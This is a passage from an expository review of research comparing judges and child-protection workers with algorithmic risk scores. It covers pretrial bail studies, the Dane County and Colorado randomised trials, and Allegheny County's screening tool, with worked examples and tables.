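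Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied a stricter test to the same records in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. A judge fails this test only if no private information from the courtroom could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions, even after allowing for some differences in what the judge cares about.

The test requires that a judge who predicts accurately and cares equally about two groups of defendants should never detain people who are less risky, on average, than those the judge releases. Private information may justify detaining some defendants whose files look safe, but those defendants must then really be risky.

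The lenient judges' records put an upper limit on how risky the defendants detained by stricter judges could have been. In another invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants in a low-risk group, and 9 of the 90 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court too, the total would be only 19. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 6 of them miss court. At most 13 of the 30 people this judge detained would therefore have missed court, or 43 percent. If half of the high-risk defendants whom the same judge released missed court, the judge detained people who were safer, on average, than those high-risk defendants. Those decisions are inconsistent with accurate predictions, whatever the judge saw in the courtroom.

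Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. They sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and allowed for sampling error. At least five of the 25 judges made systematic prediction mistakes, treating defendants with low and high recorded risk too much alike. The other judges did not necessarily predict well, because the test resolves every uncertainty about detained defendants in the judge's favour.

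A judge who fails the test may still have useful private information, but not enough to make up for mistakes in using the file. For judges who made such mistakes, Rambachan and Ludwig estimate that a statistical rule would do at least as well as current decisions under a range of assumptions about how to balance missed appearances against detention. The case for replacing every judge is weaker. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes a related paper by Rambachan, which found that doing so "has ambiguous effects" that depend on the policy maker's aims. Rambachan told The Jerusalem Post that the result depends on whether people's mistakes with recorded information outweigh any useful private information they have.

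### The defendant's face

If courtroom impressions are mostly noise, some of them should sway judges without predicting what defendants do. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) reported a promising candidate, the defendant's face, in a study of bail decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. A deep learning model given only the pixels of defendants' mug shots accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in detention that any of the paper's models could predict. The face accounts for a smaller share of all the variation, because much of what judges do is unpredictable.

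The quarter of defendants whose faces the model linked most strongly with detention had a detention rate 20.4 percentage points higher than the quarter whose faces it linked least. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Age, sex, race, skin colour and traits such as attractiveness and apparent trustworthiness explained little of how well faces predicted detention.

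To find out what the model had picked up, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered mug shots by computer to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while changing as little else as possible. They showed pairs of these pictures to volunteers, who learned to pick the face with the higher predicted chance almost 70 percent of the time. The volunteers then described the difference, and many said that one face looked better groomed. When the researchers held grooming constant and repeated this, people named a second feature, a heavier or rounder face.

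In judges' real decisions, the detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for those with the heaviest faces than for those with the thinnest. People working in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either pattern. In a separate experiment, volunteers acting as judges were also more likely to detain people whose pictures the researchers had randomly altered to look less groomed or less heavy-faced. This shows that appearance can change such decisions, although the volunteers were not real judges.

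A tidy appearance might be a sign of something, such as a stable home, that helps a judge predict who will return to court. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the two features did not seem to be simple stand-ins for drug use, mental health or social and economic position. They also examined whether differences in defendants' risk could explain the link between faces and detention, and tentatively concluded that judges' errors were a more likely explanation. If so, many judges were misreading faces, like the judge who misreads a sullen look. Their reactions would be noise, even though an algorithm can learn the pattern in them.

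### Extra facts that people did not use

Mug shots are an unfavourable test of whether extra information helps, since there is little reason to expect a face to predict behaviour. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested facts that should have helped. In the study, 645 online participants read short descriptions of real offenders and estimated how likely they were to reoffend. Some descriptions contained five basic facts, such as age and number of earlier offences. Others added ten more risk factors, including education, employment and substance use.

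Dressel and Farid had earlier found that people without legal training were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Lin and colleagues found much the same with the same data when they told participants after each prediction whether it was correct. Participants were right 64 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. But on three other datasets, people did worse than the algorithms.

With only the five basic facts, participants ranked offenders about as well as the researchers' statistical model. The ten extra facts improved the model's ranking but barely helped the participants. In one dataset with the longer descriptions, the half of offenders whom participants considered riskiest included 58 percent of those who reoffended. A half picked at random would have included 50 percent. The riskiest half according to an existing risk tool included 74 percent, and the model's included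 80 percent.

Feedback affected participants' accuracy more than extra information did. In a dataset where 11 percent of people were later arrested for a violent crime, participants without feedback classified only 60 percent of cases correctly. With feedback, they reached 83 percent by the last ten predictions. Both figures are below the 89 percent they would have scored by predicting that nobody would reoffend, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare reoffending was. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback in court, and they never learn some outcomes.

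The participants were not judges and read descriptions instead of meeting defendants. The algorithm also received the extra facts, so the experiment tests how well people use additional information but doesn't show whether judges have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. Still, the researchers gave participants written facts that were all relevant and consistent, whereas a judge has to pick the useful facts out of a short hearing that also contains irrelevant and conflicting ones.

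### Other things a judge may care about

The studies of New York judges measured missed appearances. A judge might knowingly accept a higher risk of a missed appearance to serve another aim, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly. The predicted judge could then do better than real judges on missed appearances because they were using what they saw in court to pursue these other aims. New York's narrow legal standard should limit this omitted payoffs problem.

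Kleinberg and colleagues checked several of these aims. In their simulations, following the algorithm reduced every category of crime they measured, including violent crime. They could also design the release rule to reduce racial disparities while keeping the gains. Concern about violence or racial inequality is therefore unlikely to account for the judges' results.

As a different check, Rambachan and Ludwig repeated their test under several assumptions about which recorded characteristics could change how much a judge minds detaining someone. One version allowed this to vary with race and age, and another with race and whether the charge was a felony. They still found evidence of mistakes. But they had to assume that unrecorded facts affect only the judge's prediction of risk, because if a judge could care about anything, some set of preferences would justify any decision.

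This assumption might fail for some family circumstances. A mother who comes to court to support her son may only make the judge more confident that he will return. But a defendant who is the only carer for a small child may be more likely to miss a hearing, because she has nobody to look after the child, and detaining her would also do more harm. Releasing her while detaining someone with a lower risk may be defensible, but it would count as a prediction mistake in the test. Such cases could explain the results only if they were common among the high-risk defendants whom judges released, and the records cannot show how common they were.

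New York's bail reforms have since ended money bail and pretrial detention in more than nine out of ten misdemeanour and nonviolent felony cases (Center for Court Innovation, 2021). Judges now have discretion over a smaller and more serious set of cases than these studies examined, so the estimated gains may no longer apply. The city also began showing judges the score from a new release assessment in late 2019.

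## Judges who overrule a risk score: two studies with opposite results

The New York studies compared judges with an algorithm the judges never saw. Two later studies examine judges who saw a risk score and could overrule it. In a large mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than they would have by following the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge seemed to do better than the score alone would have. Both findings can be right because the studies compared judges and scores in different ways.

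### Comparing judges at their own release rates

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judge received a report on each defendant that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The report also recommended release or detention. It recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, who made up about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

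A judge may override a risk score while agreeing with it about who is risky. For example, a judge who thinks the city jails too many people may release some defendants whom the score marks for detention. More of this judge's released defendants will then miss court or be arrested again, which the study calls misconduct. It would be wrong to count this as a prediction mistake, because it results from the judge's view of how many people to detain.

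Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. The researchers compare this with the rate if the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. If the judge differs from the score only over how many people to release, the two rates will be equal. If the judge's rate is lower, the judge is better than the score at telling who is risky, and if it is higher, the judge is worse.

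The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, so this comparison has the selective labels problem. As in New York, the researchers address this by using cases from more lenient judges who were assigned similar defendants almost at random.

Suppose judges who release 80 percent of the defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff find that 12 percent of those released commit misconduct, and judges who release 90 percent find that 13 percent do. A straight line through these two points reaches 14 percent at a release rate of 100 percent. That is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff were released, including the people whom some judges detained.

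The method assumes that the line continues straight, which is a stronger assumption than the New York comparison of lenient and strict judges requires. But the line rarely has to be extended far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the best or the worst about the remaining defendants. This barely changed the main result.

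### Most judges did worse than the score

Overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the usual rate. About 159 of every 1,000 released defendants committed misconduct, compared with roughly 135 if the judges had released the same number of people in order of their scores. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues report the same pattern in their later version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

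The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the score. Releasing people at random would give the same average misconduct rate as releasing everyone, which the researchers estimate at 14.7 percent. The rate among people the judges released was 15.9 percent. The 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so a small error in the extrapolated line could remove the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for the "nearly 70 percent" figure runs from about 42 to 97 percent, while the share of judges who did worse than the score is unlikely to be below three quarters.

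If most judges did do worse than random, they detained people who were safer than average. That takes a consistent error, such as treating a harmless fact as a warning sign, because purely noisy decisions would match a random draw. Money bail may also contribute. The study counts defendants who cannot pay as detained, so detention depends partly on money.

Judges might also have had other aims, although the law in this city, as in New York, allows them to consider only risk. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to be fairer than it, measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so the less accurate judges do not seem to have given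 up accuracy for racial fairness.

### What the better judges did differently

Differences between the judges were too persistent to be mostly luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

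Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into two groups by how likely each judge was to do worse than the score. Defendants' misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower under the better group than under the score, and 3.5 points higher under the worse group. Both groups used the recorded information in much the same way, overriding the score about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar records.

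The researchers also modelled each group's usual decisions from the recorded facts, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. These two "predicted judges" performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the score. The real judges in the better group outperformed their model, while those in the worse group underperformed theirs. The most likely explanation is that the better group had useful private information, while the worse group mostly added errors.

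Most of the private information in this city was in the written report, and judges generally made up their minds from it before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the score ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address, and a pretrial officer's warnings about threats to a victim or signs of mental illness. Judges in the worse group were less likely than the others to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release defendants who had an officer's warning or were charged with violence against an adult, both of which did predict misconduct.

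The researchers also asked judges how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 judges replied. Both groups gave similar weight to recorded facts such as criminal history. The better judges were more likely to stress the defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less likely to stress demographic facts, especially race. With so few judges, it is borderline whether chance alone could explain differences of this size.

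The better judges also used money bail less often than the others, by about 10 percentage points, and more often required supervision or set release conditions about drugs and alcohol. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, these judges may have had less misconduct partly because they changed what defendants did. A comparison of misconduct rates cannot separate this effect from better prediction based on private information.

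Some information made judges' decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and such crimes are too rare for one case to be much evidence about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, the judges released other defendants 5.4 percentage points less often on average, before returning to normal. The release rate fell by 5.6 points in the worse group of judges and did not detectably change in the better group. The drop mainly affected non-white defendants and those whom the score rated as low risk. Misconduct among the people whom judges still released did not clearly improve.

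The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, so they can't be used to limit overrides to those judges.

### The trial in Dane County

Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, a randomised trial in Dane County could show how judges would have decided without a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment, the bail tool described at the start. The judge received the tool's scores and an overall recommendation in a random half of the hearings, and neither in the other half. The judge could set cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The published results are interim because they cover 1,891 first arrests, around 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

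The researchers could work out what the tool would have recommended even when the judge did not see it. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the following comparison for the 943 hearings without the score:

| | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash bail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge set signature bond | 54.1% | 20.7% | 74.8% |
| Judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 15.8% | 25.2% |
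| Total | 63.5% | 36.5% | 100% |

The score recommended cash bail in 36.5 percent of these cases, and the judge set it in 25.2 percent without seeing the recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases, and the recommendation was harsher in about two thirds of those. When the judge could see the recommendation, the two differed in about 25 percent of cases, but the judge set cash bail about as often as before.

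To find out whether seeing the score helped judges, the researchers looked at two kinds of mistake. A false positive is setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested if released. A false negative is releasing someone who is then arrested. Because of selective labels, they can count only the false negatives directly.

Randomisation still lets researchers measure the difference in false positives. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same number in each half would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 10 more of these people when the score is available, then 10 fewer of them are given unnecessary cash bail. The total number of false positives in each half remains unknown, but the difference between the halves is 10. Using this method, the researchers found that showing the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake.

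A judge made the decision in every hearing, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to estimate how the score would have done alone. They needed to consider only the cases where the judge and the score disagreed, because the two make the same mistakes whenever they agree. When the score recommended cash bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome is on record. The outcome is missing only for the smaller number of cases where the judge was harsher than the score. For those cases, they calculated the best and worst results the score could have had.

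Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with no clear difference in false negatives. Whether the judge or the score made better decisions overall therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new arrests, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to an arrest. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the result is inconclusive, although the score made significantly more mistakes about non-white defendants. No weighting that the researchers tried made the score clearly preferable.

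They also tested a language model, Llama 3. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the recorded facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, and the preprint reports that it made more mistakes overall. But the model had no local outcomes to learn from, and its only instruction on when to set cash bail was to do so if the risks were "too high", which the prompt didn't define. The test therefore shows how strict Llama 3 was under one set of instructions, but provides little evidence about the much stronger models available in 2026, or about a model that had learned from the county's own records.

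### How a better ranking can make more mistakes

The two studies tested different scores. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own from data on local defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a tool designed for many places and a formula that turned its scores into a recommendation. Angelova and colleagues also studied 62 judges, while Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the Dane County analysis covered hearings before only one. If one judge in ten beats the score in one city, it is not surprising to find a judge elsewhere who does.

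The most important difference between the studies is the cutoff, the level of risk above which a score recommends detention or cash bail. Angelova and colleagues moved the cutoff to match each judge's release rate. The Dane County researchers used the recommendations unchanged, and these were considerably harsher than the judge's decisions.

Suppose 100 people come to court, and 20 of them would be arrested again if released. A score sorts the 100 into five groups of 20. From the riskiest group to the safest, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 people would be arrested again. A judge who has not seen the score sets cash bail for 20 people, 7 of whom would be arrested again if released. For simplicity, assume that nobody given cash bail is released.

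| Who decides | People given cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Released, then arrested | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Score, with the judge's number of cash bails | 20 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Score, with its own harsher cutoff | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The score ranks people better than the judge does. When each sets cash bail for 20 people, 11 of the 80 people the score would release would be arrested, compared with 13 of the 80 the judge released. This difference of 2.5 percentage points is close to the average that Angelova and colleagues found. But if the score's designers set the cutoff so that it recommends cash bail for 40 people, it makes 32 mistakes and the judge makes 26. Someone would therefore conclude that the judge should defer to the score if they compared the two at the same release rate, but ignore it if they compared the judge with the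 score's actual recommendations.

The harsher cutoff also prevents 7 more arrests but leads to 13 more unnecessary cash bails. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks an arrest is more than about 1.9 times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Choosing a cutoff requires a judgement about how to weigh these harms, which more data about defendants cannot settle.

The effect is strongest when the outcome is rare. In the Dane County preprint, the judge was preferable on new violent arrests even if an unnecessary cash bail was only about a third as bad as a missed violent arrest. Only about 5 percent of cases led to a new violent arrest. If 5 percent is also the share who would have been arrested on a signature bond, then a rule with a cutoff harsh enough to set cash bail for 36.5 percent of people must do so unnecessarily for at least 31.5 percent, even if it ranks everyone perfectly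 by risk. The judge set cash bail for 25.2 percent, and could have done so unnecessarily for as few as 20.2 percent.

The cutoff mattered less in the mid-Atlantic city, where the score recommended detaining about 16 percent of defendants and the judges detained 17 percent. The judges' problem there was mainly which people they detained. In Dane County, the main results do not show how the score would have done with a cutoff that matched the judge's rate. They are a good reason not to apply the score's recommendations automatically, but they do not show that the judge ranked defendants better or saw anything useful in court. The judge may simply have had a more sensible idea of how much risk justifies cash bail.

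Neither study found that an average judge with a score did better than both the score alone and the judge alone. In Dane County, researchers used the trial data to look for cases in which showing the judge the score would reduce mistakes about new arrests. The data suggested that it was worth showing only for defendants with a warning for violence and fairly high scores on the other two risks. Showing it in those cases would have lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

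### What a recommendation does besides inform

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. For defendants near the borderline, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone later arrested for a serious crime may expect less blame if an official tool had recommended release.

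The mid-Atlantic judges also responded to recommendations. Their release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The new-arrest score in the report rose from 5 to 6 at the same threshold, so the drop alone does not show that the recommendation had an effect separate from the prediction. Albright's study is better evidence of a separate effect because it isolates the recommendation.

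If recommendations work this way, a judge may defer without trusting the prediction, or override it without having private information. For example, a judge may think a defendant is safe to release but detain them because going against a recommendation to detain feels too dangerous. The cutoff then matters even when the judge has the final say, because it determines which defendants the judge can release without having to defend an override.

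### Evidence from other courts

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in criminal courts and conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They treat a tool's accuracy, its performance against judges and its effect on judges' decisions as separate questions, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. They also describe the choice of cutoff as normative.

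Earlier research they cite used the area under the curve to measure how well six pretrial tools rank defendants. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to commit misconduct scores higher than a randomly chosen defendant who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, so they ranked roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. Private information could correct only some of these errors, since others are due to chance.

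The evidence on how judges respond to these tools is more limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

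The review puts considerable weight on the Dane County trial, as the first randomised trial of such a tool in a working court. It argues that the lack of any improvement shows the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. A trial with a single judge is a narrow basis for that conclusion, even with 1,891 cases. More cases give a more precise estimate of how this judge responded to the score, but little evidence of how others would respond, and the mid-Atlantic judges differed greatly in how well they used their discretion.

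Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk tools. In the studies they reviewed, judges often overrode the tools' recommendations. One of those studies, by Stevenson and Doleac, found that a tool Virginia introduced to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison had less influence on sentencing over time.

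## Child-protection hotlines: a software fault and a randomised trial

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, an American child-protection agency has to decide whether to investigate. Agencies can't visit every family. An investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong, but without one a child may go on being hurt.

The workers who decide how to handle a call have both the caller's present concern, such as a teacher's description of a bruise, and the family's administrative history, which may include earlier reports, criminal records and use of public services. Some counties now give workers a risk score that summarises the history but does not take account of the new allegation, so the allegation is private information. It is more likely to be useful than most of what a bail judge sees in court, because it is a specific claim about the danger in question.

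### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One of its models estimated a child's chance of being placed in foster care, and another estimated the chance of a further report. Each produced a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw the highest score for any child the call concerned. A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor could approve an exception.

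For about the first year and a half, a software fault gave workers some wrong scores. Database queries sometimes returned zero instead of facts about the family, so earlier reports could be missing from the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from correct data and compared them with those the workers had seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those.

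| What the worker saw | Share of children investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases with a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Cases with a mandatory flag caused by the fault | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, in other cases | about 30% |

Workers followed the mandatory flag less often when it was wrong. They were also about twice as likely to investigate a child with a middling score if the displayed score was lower than it should have been. Among children who should have had the flag, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, even when the fault had lowered the foster-care score by more than 12 points.

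The workers had taken some account of the tool. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for children whose correct scores met the mandatory threshold rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent.

The workers could still look up the correct records in the county's data system, so they may not have needed anything from the calls to spot the algorithm's mistakes. The fault had cut the algorithm off from some of those records, which made recorded information private to the workers. A worker who saw six earlier reports in the file could tell that a score of 11 was too low without learning anything from the caller.

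The study is therefore good evidence that workers checked the records and used what they found, but weaker evidence that the calls themselves helped. Families with long histories may also prompt more alarming calls, so the caller's account may have contributed too, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the records in these data.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated children with these scores about as often as children with correct scores. They also investigated more than half of the children with a wrong mandatory flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with the same main title, used regression analysis and found a slight automation bias (following a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong) in flagged cases. Workers needed a supervisor's approval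 to reject the flag, which may have contributed.

The agency's later decisions about services suggest that many of the workers' corrections were sensible. Among investigated children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others. But the investigators may have been responding to the same family history, and there is no comparable result for children who were not investigated.

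De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would check it as carefully.

### How workers changed racial disparities

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used the same county's records to compare the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. They found that this policy would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, compared with a gap of 9 points in the workers' actual decisions.

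The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated the analysis with these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
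| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The gap between Black and white children was nearly the same before and after the tool was introduced. The workers kept the score from widening the gap, but there is little sign here that the score helped them narrow it. Fogliato and colleagues also found no effect on disparities when the tool was introduced.

The hypothetical policy also investigates more children than the workers did, which could affect the comparison, as the harsh cutoff did in Dane County. But this does not explain the whole gap, which would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory flag, about 26 percent of the total.

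A smaller gap could have meant missing children in danger. In the original analysis, the score alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the score was correct for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate. The measure is also doubtful, because it counts an investigation as correct if the child later enters foster care or is the subject of another report within two months, and the investigation itself can affect whether either happens.

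Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to learn why workers departed from the score. Some of their reasons came from the new report. One caseworker wanted to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's mental health medicine, although the tool rated the case as low risk, because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

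Other reasons concerned facts the algorithm already had. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the present situation. The worker may have been right, but a long dataset answers that sort of question better than a person can. Nine of the interviewees thought the tool overestimated the risk for families who had often dealt with public agencies. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so workers who discounted it would narrow the racial gap even if they had no private information.

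Workers were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a parent on drugs, whereas the algorithm predicted further reports and foster care. Several workers thought that a further report was a poor sign of abuse because feuding parents report each other. Because of this omitted payoffs problem, accuracy at predicting reports and foster care is a poor test of the workers' judgement.

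### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that tested whether giving workers a score protects children. The Allegheny studies cannot show this because Allegheny County introduced its score for everyone at once. The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Someone reads out the new allegation, and the team looks up the family's records and discusses what to do. In the trial, the tool also showed the team a score from 1 to 20 for each child, but only for a random half of households. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again during the trial.

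The score predicted a child's chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The model was trained on about 500,000 past records, and most of its predictive power came from the family's earlier contact with child protection. Workers could look up nearly all of this information themselves, and they knew that the score left out the current allegation. Using the score was voluntary, and their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

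Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records from across the state, which neither the algorithm nor the teams had used. Starting 30 days after the first report, they counted six kinds of hospital visit that research has linked to maltreatment. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
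|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 543 | 474 | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 166 | 132 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | 121 | 0.34 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | 45 | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | 10 | 0.59 |

All six rates were lower when teams could see the score. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 43 percent lower to about 2 percent higher. None of the six differences is statistically significant by itself at the usual 5 percent level.

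An index combining all six outcomes fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and four other methods gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The evidence for a benefit is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

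The largest change was among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from about 15 to 6 per 1,000. This result is statistically stronger (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The trial also had a software fault, which overwrote some of the random assignments, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. An attempt to fix the fault then moved 80 of the remaining children from the group without scores to the group with scores. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those 80, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.10.

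### Why high scorers did not get more visits

With or without the score, teams investigated about 30 percent of children. In both cases they investigated high scorers about as often as low scorers, even though high scorers went on to have more of the hospital visits that suggest maltreatment. The score therefore did not work in the expected way, by sending investigators to more of the children with high scores.

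Part of the explanation is that the allegation often determines the decision. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. It also rules out an investigation if the allegation would not count as abuse or neglect, however long the family's history is. Also, in the year before the new report, the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the children with a score of 20.

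The teams with the score seem to have chosen different children among those with similar scores. Random assignment makes it possible to test their choices by comparing harm among the children whom nobody investigated. That harm should be equal if teams with and without the score chose equally well. The harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower for the children left out by teams with the score, so those teams had apparently become better at recognising who was safe. This is the researchers' main test of targeting, but the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level.

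Three other tests support the same conclusion. In the first, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had used the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have made them look harder. The second test considered children with scores of 16 to 20. Without the score, the children whom teams chose to investigate had fewer recent hospital visits of the relevant kinds than the children they left out. This difference disappeared when teams had the score. Both results are significant at the 5 percent level. The third test, which used a statistical prediction of future harm, was significant only at the 10 percent level.

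### Predicting risk and predicting benefit

Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams also considered how much good a visit would do, which is different from how much danger a child is in. An invented example, in which the agency can visit only one of three children, shows the difference.

| Child | Score | Chance of serious harm without a visit | Chance with a visit | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
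| Long family history, and an investigator has just looked into the same complaint | 19 | 20% | 19% | 1 |
| Some family history, new bruises, and a new adult in the home | 11 | 12% | 5% | 7 |
| No family history, and parents are disputing custody | 2 | 1% | 1% | 0 |

Someone who ranked these children by risk would visit the first, but a visit to the second would prevent much more harm. In an actual case from Allegheny, Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker review a report about a child with a score of 20 who was already in custody. The caseworker decided against an investigation because it would serve no purpose. That decision would have been sensible even if the score was perfectly accurate.

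Adding more past cases does not solve this problem by itself. Each child either gets a visit or does not, so no record shows both outcomes for the same child. Estimating the benefit of a visit requires comparing similar children who did and did not get one, and a model that predicts foster care is not designed to make that comparison.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in Colorado came from judging benefit. Suppose the score helped only by changing whom the teams investigated. They investigated 30 percent of children, so an average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations across all children means that each visit prevented about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than a visit chosen without the score. By similar arithmetic, the children visited were about 0.14 standard deviations more at risk to begin with. Visits would therefore have had to prevent all of this additional harm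 and slightly more. This is consistent with teams picking children whom a visit would help, but both estimates are much too imprecise to confirm it.

### What the discussion notes show

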